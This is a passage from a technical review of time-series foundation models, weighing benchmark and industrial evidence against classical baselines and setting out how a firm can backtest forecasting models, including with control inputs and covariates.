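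Qiu and colleagues trained a separate model for each series, and 64% of the series have fewer than 300 values. As they point out, a neural network can't learn much from so little data. A pretrained model should have its greatest advantage on short series, so testing one would be the most interesting comparison on these data, but they didn't do it.

Their smaller tests show why one baseline isn't enough. On wind power data, linear regression had an average error of 0.58, against 0.65 for PatchTST. On weekly flu cases, its error was 4.86, against 0.84 for PatchTST. On stock prices, vector autoregression, a classical method that models several series together, beat both.

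FoundTS and GIFT-Eval mostly agreed about the models of 2024. PatchTST's early lead on GIFT-Eval came at medium and long horizons, and most FoundTS datasets test long horizons. The two benchmarks appear to conflict because newer models have since joined the GIFT-Eval leaderboard and overtaken PatchTST. In September 2026, *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) still repeated the older conclusion, summarizing recent benchmarks as finding TSFMs competitive with finely tuned models but no better.

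Small choices in the test procedure can matter more than the choice of model. Programs usually score forecasts in batches, and many researchers' code discarded the last batch if it was incomplete. With this discarding in place, Qiu and colleagues could lower PatchTST's error on one electrical transformer dataset from 0.420 to 0.348 just by raising the batch size from 1 to 512. That 17% improvement is spurious and about seven times as large as Tiny Time Mixer's lead over Auto-AR.

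The way researchers pick a small training sample also affects a model's error. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Timer on a fraction of another transformer dataset. Its squared error was 0.288 when the training windows were spread evenly over the whole training period, and 0.456 when they all came from the beginning. FoundTS uses evenly spread windows by default, which makes comparisons between models consistent. But a factory with a new production line has only one short stretch of recent data, so fine-tuning may not help as much there.

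### One household's electricity

Karaouli and colleagues ran a much smaller test in their 2025 workshop paper, using two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home, a series that no model had previously trained on. Each forecast used 128 days of history to predict the next 128. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained only on this home, had an average absolute error of 4.28. TimesFM-2.0, which has 500 million parameters and was fine-tuned on the same data, had an error of 4.49.

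The small dedicated model therefore won this comparison by 5%. But in another table in the paper, which gives zero-shot results for the same context and horizon, TimesFM scores 4.63 and TiRex scores 3.78, which is better than the trained network's score. If both tables cover the same test days, the most accurate model in the experiment was a foundation model that had not been trained on data from the home.

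Two years of daily data also contain very few independent 256-day stretches, so a 5% gap could easily reverse in a neighboring home. The five training runs with different random starts show only that SAMFormer's result is repeatable on this home. The comparison has no seasonal naive or exponential smoothing forecast, so a reader can't tell whether any of these models was worth using.

### A minimum set of baselines

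A company that tests a TSFM on its own series should include at least these opponents:

1. **Seasonal naive and the company's current forecast.** The first shows whether the series is predictable at all. The second is what the new model would actually replace.
2. **An average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing**, both with seasonal terms. *Foundation or Formula?* repeats the criticism that TSFM papers prefer under-tuned classical methods to the combinations that win forecasting competitions. If many of the values are zero, as with spare parts, a simple average of past demand belongs here too.
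3. **Linear autoregression with a long lookback.** It should cover the longest important cycle, so at least 168 steps for hourly data with a weekly pattern. Auto-AR's code is public.
4. **Gradient-boosted trees** with recent values, calendar features and every covariate that the TSFM receives.
5. **One neural network trained on all the company's series together**, such as PatchTST or N-HiTS.
6. **A pretrained tabular model**, if covariates matter. It takes little extra work because it can use the same table as the trees.

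Each method must be tuned equally thoroughly. If the engineers try twenty ways of fine-tuning the TSFM, they should also try twenty settings for the trees. Goktas and colleagues' procedure is a good template. They slide a window along the history, fit each method on the earlier part, choose its settings by the error on the next stretch, and keep the final test period out of the tuning. Qiu and colleagues allowed up to eight settings per method, which is few enough for most companies to try.

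Zero-shot and fine-tuned results belong in separate columns. Matching a network trained on two years of plant data is a good result for a zero-shot model, because it needed no training on that data. A fine-tuned model that only matches the network has used the same data and probably cost more to run. For a new machine with a few weeks of readings, the trained network may not be a realistic comparison, but the linear model still is, since it can train on the same few hundred values that the TSFM takes as context.

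## What tests on company and industrial data show

The fourth test of a BERT moment is whether the models' lead on public benchmarks carries over to companies' own data. There are three kinds of evidence on this, and outsiders can check some more fully than others.

Tests on public industry data are the easiest to check because anyone can repeat them, but developers can also train models on the same data. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), for example, uses four retail datasets that anyone can obtain from their providers, including sales from Dominick's and Corporación Favorita.

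Some companies have released measurements from their own systems as benchmarks. These are closer to real use, and outsiders can still test models on them. But the company decides which series to publish and may have its own model to promote.

Other company data stay private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests, look for faults in the series or check how carefully the competing models were tuned. They also can't find out how many disappointing tests a firm ran before it published a good one. They can only judge whether the method makes sense and whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other.

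### Electricity use in eight school buildings

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, Montet, Pasquier and Wolf (2025) promised to test models on both public and proprietary industrial data. They used onTime, an open-source library from their group, to compare nine pretrained models from Amazon, Salesforce and Google with four trained neural networks and three statistical methods. Six of their eight datasets are public.

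The other two datasets are only loosely industrial. One covers the hourly electricity use of eight buildings at the researchers' engineering school in Fribourg, Switzerland, and the other contains weather readings from the same area. The researchers offer the weather data on request but not the building data, so the building data is the truly private part of the test.

Each model received 512 past values and forecast the next 96. The pretrained models worked zero-shot, while the others trained on the first 80% of each dataset. The score is the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values, so 0.23 means the errors add up to 23% of consumption. The table compares Chronos-Bolt Base, one of the two best pretrained models, with whichever of the seven other methods did best on each dataset. The last column shows how many of the nine pretrained models beat that method.

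| Dataset | Best other method | Chronos-Bolt Base | Pretrained models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish electricity demand | 0.083 (TiDE) | 0.051 | 9 of 9 |
| Electricity transformer, hourly | 0.353 (ARIMA) | 0.333 | 9 of 9 |
| Electricity transformer, 15-minute | 0.233 (seasonal naive) | 0.233 | 1 of 9 |
| Exchange rates | 0.023 (seasonal naive) | 0.026 | 0 of 9 |
| German weather | 1.07 (seasonal naive) | 4.63 | 1 of 9 |
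| Zurich electricity | 0.055 (TiDE) | 0.044 | 1 of 9 |
| School buildings | 0.324 (TiDE) | 0.229 | 9 of 9 |
| Fribourg weather | 1.09 (TiDE) | 1.38 | 3 of 9 |

On the private building data, the pretrained models all beat the other methods. Chronos-Bolt Base had no training on these buildings, but its error was 29% lower than that of TiDE, a small neural network trained on the buildings' records, and 45% lower than that of seasonal naive.

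The test is also small. The last fifth of the building records covers about 14 weeks, enough for roughly 19 separate four-day forecasts per building but too short to include both a heating season and a summer.

The losses included exchange rates, which move almost at random, so there is little pattern for any model to find. On Zurich's electricity, eight of the nine pretrained models lost to TiDE, and three of the four Salesforce models had more than three times its error. Fine-tuning on the Zurich data fixed this, cutting the error of the largest Chronos model, which had lost to TiDE, from 0.064 to 0.027. On the school buildings, however, fine-tuning on a third of the training data made all four models tested worse.

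The weather scores are close to useless because temperatures and rainfall are often near zero, so dividing the error by their total can inflate it enormously. On the German weather data, the large Chronos model scores 0.50 and the tiny one 13.0, a gap due more to the measure than to the models.

The table also favors the rivals because it uses the best of the seven, chosen after the results were known. Compared with one method at a time, Chronos-Bolt Base beats TiDE on seven of the eight datasets and seasonal naive on five.

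### Datadog's telemetry

Datadog's benchmark, BOOM, is far larger. According to *This Time is Different*, it contains 350 million values in 2,807 series from Datadog's monitoring of its own computer systems, with no customer data. Most of these series are groups of related measurements, such as counts of failed requests for each type of error. The median group has 60 members, whereas most series in GIFT-Eval are not grouped.

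The measurements also differ from sales or electricity demand data. A count of failed requests can stay at zero for days and then jump into the thousands. The series have longer flat stretches, more extreme spikes, weaker cycles and less connection between one value and the next than those in GIFT-Eval. Some are so flat that the seasonal naive forecast makes almost no error, and dividing by that error would give absurd scores, so Datadog's researchers scored the worst of these series separately.

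*A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on BOOM, which was possible because the data had been released. The table combines both sets of results. As on GIFT-Eval, each score is relative to seasonal naive, and lower is better.

| Model | MASE | CRPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 1.0 | 0.617 | 0.375 | *This Time is Different* |
| Moirai, base version | 0.710 | 0.428 | *This Time is Different* |
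| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.725 | 0.447 | *This Time is Different* |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 0.726 | 0.451 | *This Time is Different* |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 | *This Time is Different* |
| Toto 2.0 (313M) | 0.585 | 0.353 | Choudhry and colleagues |
| TiRex-2 | 0.642 | 0.386 | Choudhry and colleagues |
| Chronos-2 | 0.655 | 0.394 | Choudhry and colleagues |
| PatchTST-FM | 0.681 | 0.407 | Choudhry and colleagues |

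In tests by Datadog's researchers, three general models had 12% to 14% less error than Auto-ARIMA by MASE on observability data, which was unlike most of what the models had trained on. The researchers still wrote that general models "struggle to generalize to observability data". They didn't test any neural network trained on the target series. They argue that a monitoring system with millions of series can't train a complex model for each one. That is fair for Datadog, but a factory with forty sensors could train one for each.

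Datadog makes both the BOOM benchmark and Toto, the model that wins it. The company took Toto's training data from its production systems and BOOM from its staging systems, where engineers usually try out software before release, so the test series are not in the training data. BOOM is still not a neutral test, because both sets of systems belong to one company and probably run much of the same software.

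Choudhry and colleagues' results allow an estimate of this home advantage. On GIFT-Eval, the four newer models are practically tied, with MASE scores between 0.697 and 0.705. On BOOM, Toto 2.0 has 9% less error than TiRex-2 and 11% less than Chronos-2. The models forecast each series separately, so Toto's lead doesn't come from an ability to connect related series. Khwaja and colleagues' rankings show a similar pattern. The 22-million-parameter Toto ranks behind Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval but well ahead of it on BOOM, although Chronos-2 is more than five times as large.

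So pretraining on a company's own kind of data seems to improve results on that company's series by about 10%. A firm that buys a general model can reasonably use the BOOM scores of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, rather than Toto's, as a guide to what it might get on similar telemetry.

### Two failures with two days of history

*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Huawei, reached a much more negative conclusion about similar data. The researchers tested six pretrained models on 50 series of requests to Huawei's cloud service from four regions of China, totalled every five minutes over 30 days, and released the data. They forecast at three horizons. Seasonal naive, which copied the previous day, beat every pretrained model in all 12 combinations of region and horizon. TimesFM's error was typically about twice that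 of seasonal naive.

In Toner and colleagues' own table, a pretrained model called VisionTS beat a simple linear model in five of the 12 combinations, although they state that the linear model beat all the pretrained ones. This does little to support the case for foundation models, because VisionTS was pretrained on photographs, and on one region's data its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with those of seasonal naive, so it was in effect copying the previous season's values.

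Moirai's forecasts were sometimes unstable, which would worry an operator more than the averages. It gave a sensible forecast at one time step, a chaotic one five minutes later and a sensible one five minutes after that, although its input had barely changed. An average over thousands of forecasts can hide this instability, but plotting a few dozen consecutive forecasts will usually reveal it.

The test put the models at a disadvantage in several ways. Toner and colleagues used the smallest Chronos and a small Moirai. They left out highly random series, which is sensible but favors a method that copies regular cycles. Most important, the models received at most 520 past values, or 43 hours. Seasonal naive was set to a daily cycle, while the models had to infer the cycle length from less than two cycles.

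The same limit affects Za'ter and Hodge's (2026) study of the Texas power grid, *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*. They forecast solar power, wind power and demand a day ahead, using five-minute data for 2017 and 2018. They gave each model at most two days of history, so a model forecasting Monday's demand might have seen only the weekend. The demand figures are real, but the solar and wind figures used as actual output are estimates calculated from weather records.

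The table shows their solar results. Each figure is the average error as a percentage of the peak value. The last column is for sites that the researchers left out of the training data.

| Model | Zero-shot | 20% of the training year | Full year | Full year, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 9.3 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 11.2 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| TFT (trained) | – | 16.3 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
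| PatchTST (trained) | – | 16.3 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| LSTM (trained) | – | 27.1 | 6.7 | 12.4 |

Za'ter and Hodge call zero-shot accuracy far too low for running a grid, and these figures support that judgment. After fine-tuning on about ten weeks of data, the pretrained models had roughly half the error of the best of the trained networks. With a full year of data, the advantage nearly disappears, and TFT beats TimesFM on a measure that gives large errors more weight. At new sites, the pretrained models lead again, with TimesFM's error 23% lower than TFT's. This helps a company that opens solar farms faster than it can collect records from them.

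Weather data help the trained networks as well. With weather inputs, a trained transformer called TimeXer reached 3.5% on solar power, slightly better than TimesFM, which couldn't use weather data.

The exact numbers are somewhat suspect. Za'ter and Hodge list errors for ten models at five amounts of training data, and in all 50 cases the error for wind is between 0.12 and 0.23 points higher than the error for solar. Solar power stops every night and wind doesn't, so it is very odd that the two errors are so close in every case. The models are also old. The test uses the first version of TimesFM, from 2024.

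Models from 2026 can usually take at least 4,096 past values, which is two weeks of five-minute readings. Both studies are good evidence that a firm shouldn't limit a model to two days of history, but until someone repeats them with two weeks, which would take little effort, they aren't a good guide to the results a firm would get today.

Results from telecommunications are more favorable. *Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting* (Liu, Farkiani and Crowley, 2025) tested IBM's Tiny Time Mixer on 40 weeks of traffic from an internet provider, at several levels from whole institutions to single addresses. With little or no training on this traffic, the model matched or beat GRU and LSTM neural networks fully trained on it. These are fairly weak baselines, though. In Montet and colleagues' tests, GRU did worse than seasonal naive on five of eight datasets.

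### Drilling rigs, tablet presses and a metro train

Haugland, Gulin and colleagues published the widest test on physical machinery, *IND-Eval*, in October 2026. It contains 187 forecasting tasks from nine public sources. They work for Cognite, which sells data software to industrial companies, but none of the three models they compared was Cognite's. Many of the readings are only seconds apart. Six of the sources are not in GIFT-Eval, and their forecast horizons run from five minutes to two days. On average across the sources, three-quarters of the tasks involve forecasting several related measurements together, compared with about a fifth in GIFT-Eval.

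The table gives each model's MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Source | Tasks | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wells | 20 | 0.847 | 0.837 | **0.756** |
| Offshore drilling | 42 | 0.915 | **0.899** | 0.924 |
| Test rig for mixed flows in pipes | 12 | 0.754 | 0.957 | **0.617** |
| Microgrid | 3 | 0.864 | 0.901 | **0.841** |
| Pharmaceutical tablet press | 75 | 0.744 | 0.736 | **0.729** |
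| Air compressor on a metro train | 3 | 0.409 | 0.394 | **0.354** |
| Electricity transformers | 16 | 0.853 | 0.856 | **0.836** |
| Customers' electricity meters | 8 | **0.680** | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Solar plants (simulated) | 8 | 0.891 | 0.911 | **0.869** |
| All nine, equally weighted | 187 | 0.755 | 0.779 | **0.713** |

TimesFM-3 has the best overall score, 0.713, and leads on seven of the nine sources. On offshore drilling it comes last, with 0.924. Its forecasts there are only 8% better than the reference and slightly worse than TiRex-2's. Scores vary more between sources than between models. Haugland and colleagues found an average difference of 0.18 between two sources, compared with only 0.05 between two models on the same source.

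The overall score also depends heavily on the metro compressor, which supplies three of the 187 tasks but counts for a ninth of the result because each source has equal weight. Without it, TimesFM-3's score would rise from 0.713 to about 0.78.

Even 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is so weak. Drilling and tablet pressing have no fixed cycle, so for 152 of the tasks the "seasonal naive" baseline just repeats the last reading. A plant engineer could easily do better with a linear model. Haugland and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any classical or trained alternative, so a firm can use their results to choose among three pretrained models but not to decide whether to use one at all.

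They also removed some stretches in which a machine was idle or its readings were nearly constant. This makes sense for a benchmark, but real machines are often idle, and a forecast that repeats the last reading is almost impossible to beat on such stretches. A firm that tests on all its sensor data should therefore expect a smaller lead.

The ranking can also change with the measure. TimesFM-3 has the best CRPS on drilling, at 0.494. On the microgrid, all three models have similar MASE, but Chronos-2 has a CRPS of 0.948 while the other two score about 0.5. This means its central forecasts were about as accurate as the others', but the ranges it gave around them were poor.

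Memorization probably doesn't explain the good scores. Haugland and colleagues looked up each source in the models' documentation and found no sign that any of the three models had trained on the six sources that GIFT-Eval lacks. They can't rule out such training, because no developer has fully disclosed its training data. TimesFM-3 still leads on those six sources alone, with a score of 0.674.

### A backtest a firm can run

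Results vary so much between sources that a firm has to test the models on its own series. In a backtest, the models forecast past dates using only the information the firm had at the time. The town's grid operator could run one as follows.

1. **Fix the rules before running anything.** The operator writes down the series, the horizon, the models, the cost of errors and the saving that would justify a switch. *Foundation or Formula?* froze its protocol in this way and recorded every departure from it. Without such a record, it is tempting to drop the substation on which the favorite did badly.

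2. **Start the test after the models' training ended.** Developers seldom give an exact date, so Haugland and colleagues used release dates as a substitute. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, which leaves the 13 weeks from September to November. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so the operator can test it on a full year, including a winter. An older model with a year of clean results may be a safer choice than a newer one with a single season.

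3. **Roll the forecast date forward.** At the hour when the operator really schedules its plants, each model receives the data that had arrived by then and forecasts the next day. The date then moves on by a day, which gives 91 forecasts per substation in 13 weeks. If temperature is an input, the models must get the weather forecast issued that morning and not the temperature measured later.

4. **Tune the rivals on earlier data.** The current forecast, the trees and the linear model all get their settings from the period before September. This can use a lot of computing time. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, the search for good settings for two models took 3,958 runs and at least 4,305 hours of machine time. A firm can manage with far fewer.

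5. **Report each asset separately, and price the errors.** An average error treats a shortage and a surplus as equally bad, and they seldom are.

A small invented example shows how much the prices can matter. Suppose the operator loses €300 for every megawatt of evening demand that it failed to schedule, because it has to buy power at short notice, and €100 for every megawatt that it scheduled for nothing. Here are four evenings, in megawatts:

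| Evening | Demand | Foundation model | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | 54 | 52 | 57 |
| 3 | 52 | 51 | 54 |
| 4 | 58 | 53 | 56 |

The trees' errors cost less than the foundation model's, although they are slightly larger on average (2.5 megawatts compared with 2.25). The foundation model's forecast was too low every evening, by 9 megawatts in total, which costs 9 × €300 = €2,700. The trees' forecasts were too high by 8 megawatts in total and too low by 2, which costs 8 × €100 + 2 × €300 = €1,400.

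This comparison is unfair to the foundation model, because the operator used its median forecast. When shortages cost three times as much as surpluses, the operator should schedule more than the median. The cheapest level is the quantile

shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 300 / (300 + 100) = 75%

Suppose the foundation model's 75% quantile is 2.5 megawatts above its median. Using that quantile changes the four forecasts to 51.5, 54.5, 53.5 and 55.5, with a total surplus of 3.5 and a shortage of 2.5, and the cost falls to €1,100. The trees' forecasts also need to move to their 75% quantile. If that is 1 megawatt above their median, their cost is €1,400 again. The foundation model now has the lower cost, so the ranking has changed twice without any change to either model.

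Next, suppose the operator runs the full 13 weeks for three areas, using the 75% quantile throughout. The costs are in thousands of euros:

| Area | Current forecast | Trees | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 120 | 105 | 90 |
| Hospital | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Steelworks | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 163 | 177 |

If the operator had compared only the total costs of the current forecast and the foundation model, it would have seen a 12% saving and might have switched everything to the foundation model. The separate rows show that this would have raised the steelworks' costs. The trees are cheaper overall, and using them for the steelworks and the foundation model elsewhere would have cost only 147.

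That last figure is too optimistic because it relies on picking each winner after the results are known. It would be safer to pick the winners using the first seven weeks and count the savings over the last six.

Choudhry and colleagues provide some evidence on how well past results guide such choices. They fed each model several altered versions of the same history, such as only the latest half, and used backtests on earlier data to select up to three versions. They then averaged the forecasts from those versions with the forecast from the unaltered history. This lowered MASE by 0.5% to 5.9% for all four models on all three benchmarks they tried. With Chronos-2, picking the versions by backtest lowered the error by 1.0%, while picking them at random raised it by 4.8%.

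Past results therefore help modestly in choosing a version. On 53 of the GIFT-Eval tasks, the method that chose in advance cut CRPS by 0.4% to 1.3%, while choosing the best version for each forecast after seeing the outcome would have cut it by 17% to 19%.

The operator should also check whether a saving could be due to chance, using weekly rather than daily savings because neighboring days tend to have similar weather. In the town, the foundation model saves €15,000 over the trees, or about €1,150 a week. If the weekly savings have a standard deviation of €1,500, the 95% interval for their average is about €250 to €2,060, so the saving is probably real. At the hospital, the saving is about €77 a week. If the standard deviation there is €200, the 95% interval includes zero, and the operator may as well keep whichever method is easier to run.

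## Forecasting machines and processes driven by controls and outside inputs

A steelworks' electricity demand can jump because someone starts a furnace, and earlier readings may contain no sign of the jump. In many industrial processes, a command, program or timetable sets the next value, so a model given only past values lacks the most useful information.

Suppose a milling machine draws 8 amperes while it cuts and 2 while its tool moves through air, and the last ten readings are all 8. A model with only this history will forecast about 8, or a value between 2 and 8 if it has learned that cuts end. But the machine's program will lift the tool in one second, so anyone with the program can forecast the drop to 2.

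The planned tool speed is a known-future covariate because the program fixes it in advance. The machine's vibration is a past covariate because sensor readings exist only up to the present. A fair test gives the model the planned tool speed for the next five seconds, not the speed measured later.

### A steel plant and a milling machine

Calisir and Leszek (2026) tested both situations in *A comparison of open time-series foundation models for industrial manufacturing applications*. One dataset contains a year of energy use at a steel plant in 15-minute steps, and the models forecast the next day. The other covers 18 runs of a computer-controlled machine milling S-shapes into wax, and the models forecast the current drawn by the spindle, which turns the tool, over the next five seconds. The known-future inputs were the hour and weekday for the steel plant, and planned speeds, accelerations,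 feed rate and clamp pressure for the machine.

The table gives average absolute errors. GTT is a foundation model whose pretraining data included manufacturing data.

| Model | Inputs | Steel plant | Milling machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | History | 11.31 | 4.98 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | History | 10.03 | about 4.85 |
| GTT, fine-tuned | History | 10.19 | 4.56 |
| Chronos-2, best version | History and known-future inputs | 10.34 | 4.09 |
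| CatBoost | Known-future inputs only | 10.50 | 2.93 |
| Simple average | None | – | 4.85 |

On the steel data, the foundation models beat every simpler model that had only the history. CatBoost's result is more surprising, because its inputs included the hour and weekday but none of the plant's past consumption. It could learn little more than the average consumption at each hour of the week, yet its error was 7% lower than zero-shot Chronos-2's and only 5% higher than the fine-tuned version's. The plant evidently runs on a regular schedule, which Chronos-2 can infer from the history.

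The milling machine has no such timetable, and from history alone only fine-tuned GTT beat the simple average, by 6%. With the planned controls, Chronos-2's error fell to 4.35 zero-shot and 4.09 fine-tuned, but CatBoost's was another 28% lower. CatBoost predicts the current at each moment from the controls at that moment, which largely determine it on this machine. Chronos-2 processes values in patches of 16, or 1.6 seconds of milling, which may blur quick changes of direction.

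This is a small test. All 18 runs together last at most 69 minutes, and about a fifth of the data was for testing. The shortest run has 462 readings, fewer than the 512 in one input window. Every run cuts the same shape into the same material, so CatBoost's lead might shrink on a new part. CatBoost also can't detect that a worn tool draws more current under the same commands, because it never receives the recent current. Adding those readings would be an obvious improvement. Another would be to use CatBoost to forecast from the controls and a foundation model to forecast CatBoost's remaining error. Calisir and Leszek tried neither, so the table probably doesn't include the best method for this machine.

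### Inputs that move first

Some inputs are useful because they change before the target does. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such inputs. Its benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, has 28 artificial patterns, such as straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves and random walks. Each pattern appears in three settings: alone, with an unrelated series of the same kind, and with a copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead. The forecast also covers 48 steps, so the copy's history already contains every value to be predicted.

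Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto barely used the copy. Without it, Chronos-2's error on random walks was 1.02 times the error from repeating the last value. With it, the ratio was 0.98, though perfect copying would have brought the error to zero. All three models also made forecasts that were too close to the historical average. On trends and cycles, Chronos-2's forecasts erred toward the average 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%, where 50% would be ideal. The models also underestimated exponential growth. The real series changed 1.9 times as much per step as Chronos-2's forecast.

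Some of the results for Moirai and Toto look wrong. On series that jump between flat levels, adding an unrelated series raised both models' relative error from 1.04 to 2.07. Two networks this different are very unlikely to get worse by exactly the same amount, so the test program may have scored the wrong series. The Chronos-2 results show no sign of this.

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential growth alone improved several error measures by more than half. Fine-tuning it on leading copies alone cut its typical error by 24%, though it was still far from copying perfectly. Training it on all the patterns together reduced the error with leading copies by less than 2%. The group suspects that the network's design prevents it from having all these skills at once. One training recipe is limited evidence for this, and they acknowledge that the model trained on leading copies might have improved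 further with more training.

Chronos-2 can copy from an input series without fine-tuning if the delay is short. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, built a target that repeats a random series exactly, 8 or 16 steps later. Supplying that series lowered Chronos-2's error from 0.80 to 0.19 at a delay of 8 steps and to 0.31 at 16. TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and t0 gained almost nothing from the series' history. A small linear regression fitted to the same history had an error of 0.001, so the history contained the information needed to predict the target.

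Ghoroghchian and colleagues also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, an 840-parameter linear model, on real sensor data from two gauges 100 miles apart on the Delaware River. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between the gauges, so upstream readings can help predict downstream readings up to 14 hours ahead. They trained DLinear on the river data. Adding the upstream readings lowered DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69 and Chronos-2's from 7.16 to 6.74.

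The indicator clearly helped Chronos-2 less than DLinear, but Chronos-2 started from a better forecast, and the two models ended up almost equally accurate. DLinear had a clearer lead in squared error, which was 25% lower than Chronos-2's. Squared error gives large misses more weight, which would matter to someone who forecasts floods. However, the test covered only about 38 days on one river.

### Why covariates help on the leaderboards

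These failures seem to conflict with the public benchmarks, where covariates help a good deal. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates, Meyer and colleagues list skill scores of 48.2% for TimesFM-3, 47.0% for Chronos-2 and 46.2% for t0-beta. The original TiRex, which forecasts each series by itself, scores 38.7% on these tasks, 7.5 to 9.5 points behind the other three. Over all 100 tasks, it trails them by 4 to 6 points.

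Running one model with and without the covariates is more informative. Meyer and colleagues did this for t0-alpha, the smaller t0 model. Known-future covariates raised its skill from 36.7% to 43.0% across 30 tasks, while past covariates raised it from 32.9% to 35.6% across 12. However, known-future covariates made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, including one by 15%.

The tasks that gained most from outside inputs explain much of the conflict. For German electricity prices, the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind generation cut t0-alpha's loss by 51%. For a drugstore chain, planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%. These inputs have an immediate effect, since a closed shop sells nothing that day. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the electricity inputs by 16 hours, the loss roughly doubled, so the model was matching each hour's inputs to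 that hour's price.

Even a relevant input adds little if the history already contains the pattern. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) studied a university building. Calendar, weather and past-consumption inputs lowered TimesFM-3's average error by only 0.04 kWh, but on holidays, when the usual weekly pattern doesn't hold, they lowered it from 34.40 to 24.76 kWh.

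Many industrial controls behave differently from promotions or opening hours. A heater warms a tank over many minutes, and a valve takes effect only after the liquid has travelled down a pipe. Readings may also be a fraction of a second apart, much more frequent than any in fev-bench. The benchmark's covariate scores are therefore a poor guide for a plant run by heaters and valves, though they are a fair guide for one whose main input is a shift calendar.

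### Machines that respond slowly

Take a tank whose temperature follows this rule, where u is the heater setting:

temperatureₜ = 0.9 × temperatureₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × uₜ₋₁

Raising the heater setting by 10 units warms the tank by 1 degree after one step, 1.9 after two, 2.7 after three and eventually 10. A regression that links temperature only to the heater setting at the same moment can't represent this build-up. Engineers usually model such gradual effects by fitting an equation to the plant's records, a method called system identification. Its simplest version, ARX, predicts the output from recent outputs and inputs.

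*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated machines. It changed the planned input, for instance by doubling it or switching it off, and compared the forecast change in output with the true change. Chronos-2 usually got the direction right but predicted only 33% to 80% of the true effect. TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, with their standard way of reading covariates, predicted almost no effect. On a simple vibrating system, Chronos-2's error was 0.57 (1 is as bad as predicting no change) with 8,192 past readings. ARX's error was 0.02 with 256 readings, helped by an equation that has exactly the right form for that system.

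Results on real equipment were similar. The table shows forecast errors on three public datasets and one from Won's own test rig. A score of 1 is no better than forecasting the average of the period. The last column shows the best result among the classical equations Won reports for each dataset, which slightly overstates their accuracy.

| Equipment | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | Best classical equation |
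|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener–Hammerstein electronic circuit | 0.556 | 0.182 | 0.125 |
| Two connected water tanks | 1.197 | 0.428 | 0.495 |
| Silverbox (circuit that imitates a spring) | 0.544 | 0.629 | 0.039 |
| Vibrating beam with friction | 0.303 | 0.195 | 0.045 |

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes and used only simulated machines. It helped on three of the four datasets, and on the water tanks it statistically tied with the classical equation. Silverbox vibrates faster than the simulated machines did, which explains part of the failure on that dataset. The standard Chronos-2 lost on all four by a factor of more than two. These datasets have one input and one output, the setting for which engineers developed the classical equations, and a plant with forty interacting inputs would be harder for those equations to model. Still, a company with a machine like these should fit such an equation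 before it tries a foundation model.

Won's comparison doesn't include TimesFM-3 or t0, but Choi and colleagues found related weaknesses. They put a brief spike in one series and a response in the target some steps later, and included nine earlier examples of the same pairing in the history. TimesFM-3 forecast a response when the two coincided, but a much smaller one at even a short delay. TiRex-2 and t0 forecast only small responses at every delay.

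### Plans that are new, uncertain or misleading

A schedule may contain settings that the machine has never used. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for planned inputs inside and outside the range in each series' history. If a patient has received doses of 1 and 3, a planned dose of 2 is inside the range and 4 is outside. Across six foundation models, the error was higher for inputs outside the range in 52 of 54 comparisons. The data come from medical records, simulated patients and rivers, not factories. Pan and colleagues ran no fitted models, and some of the increase must come from the task itself, since the effect of a patient's first treatment is hard for any method to forecast.

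Other "known" inputs are themselves forecasts, such as the wind speed used to predict a wind farm's output. Choi and colleagues had each model forecast wind speed and power together, then fed its median wind forecast back in as if it were known. For TimesFM-3, this cut the share of outcomes inside the 80% range from 72% to 26%, because the median forecast left out the uncertainty in the wind. Running the model on 100 possible wind paths and pooling the results brought the share back to 72%. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned Chronos-2 was the best of three models when the future inputs were accurate, but the trained network TimesNet overtook it as the inputs became noisier.

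The hardest problem arises when someone uses the forecast to choose a setting. If operators open a cooling valve whenever a machine works hard, the records show more cooling at higher temperatures, and a model that extrapolates from them could forecast that opening the valve heats the machine. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, simulated similar cases in which a third factor drives both the control and the outcome, and the control has no effect. Chronos-2 predicted an effect of 0.47, and ordinary regression predicted 0.42.

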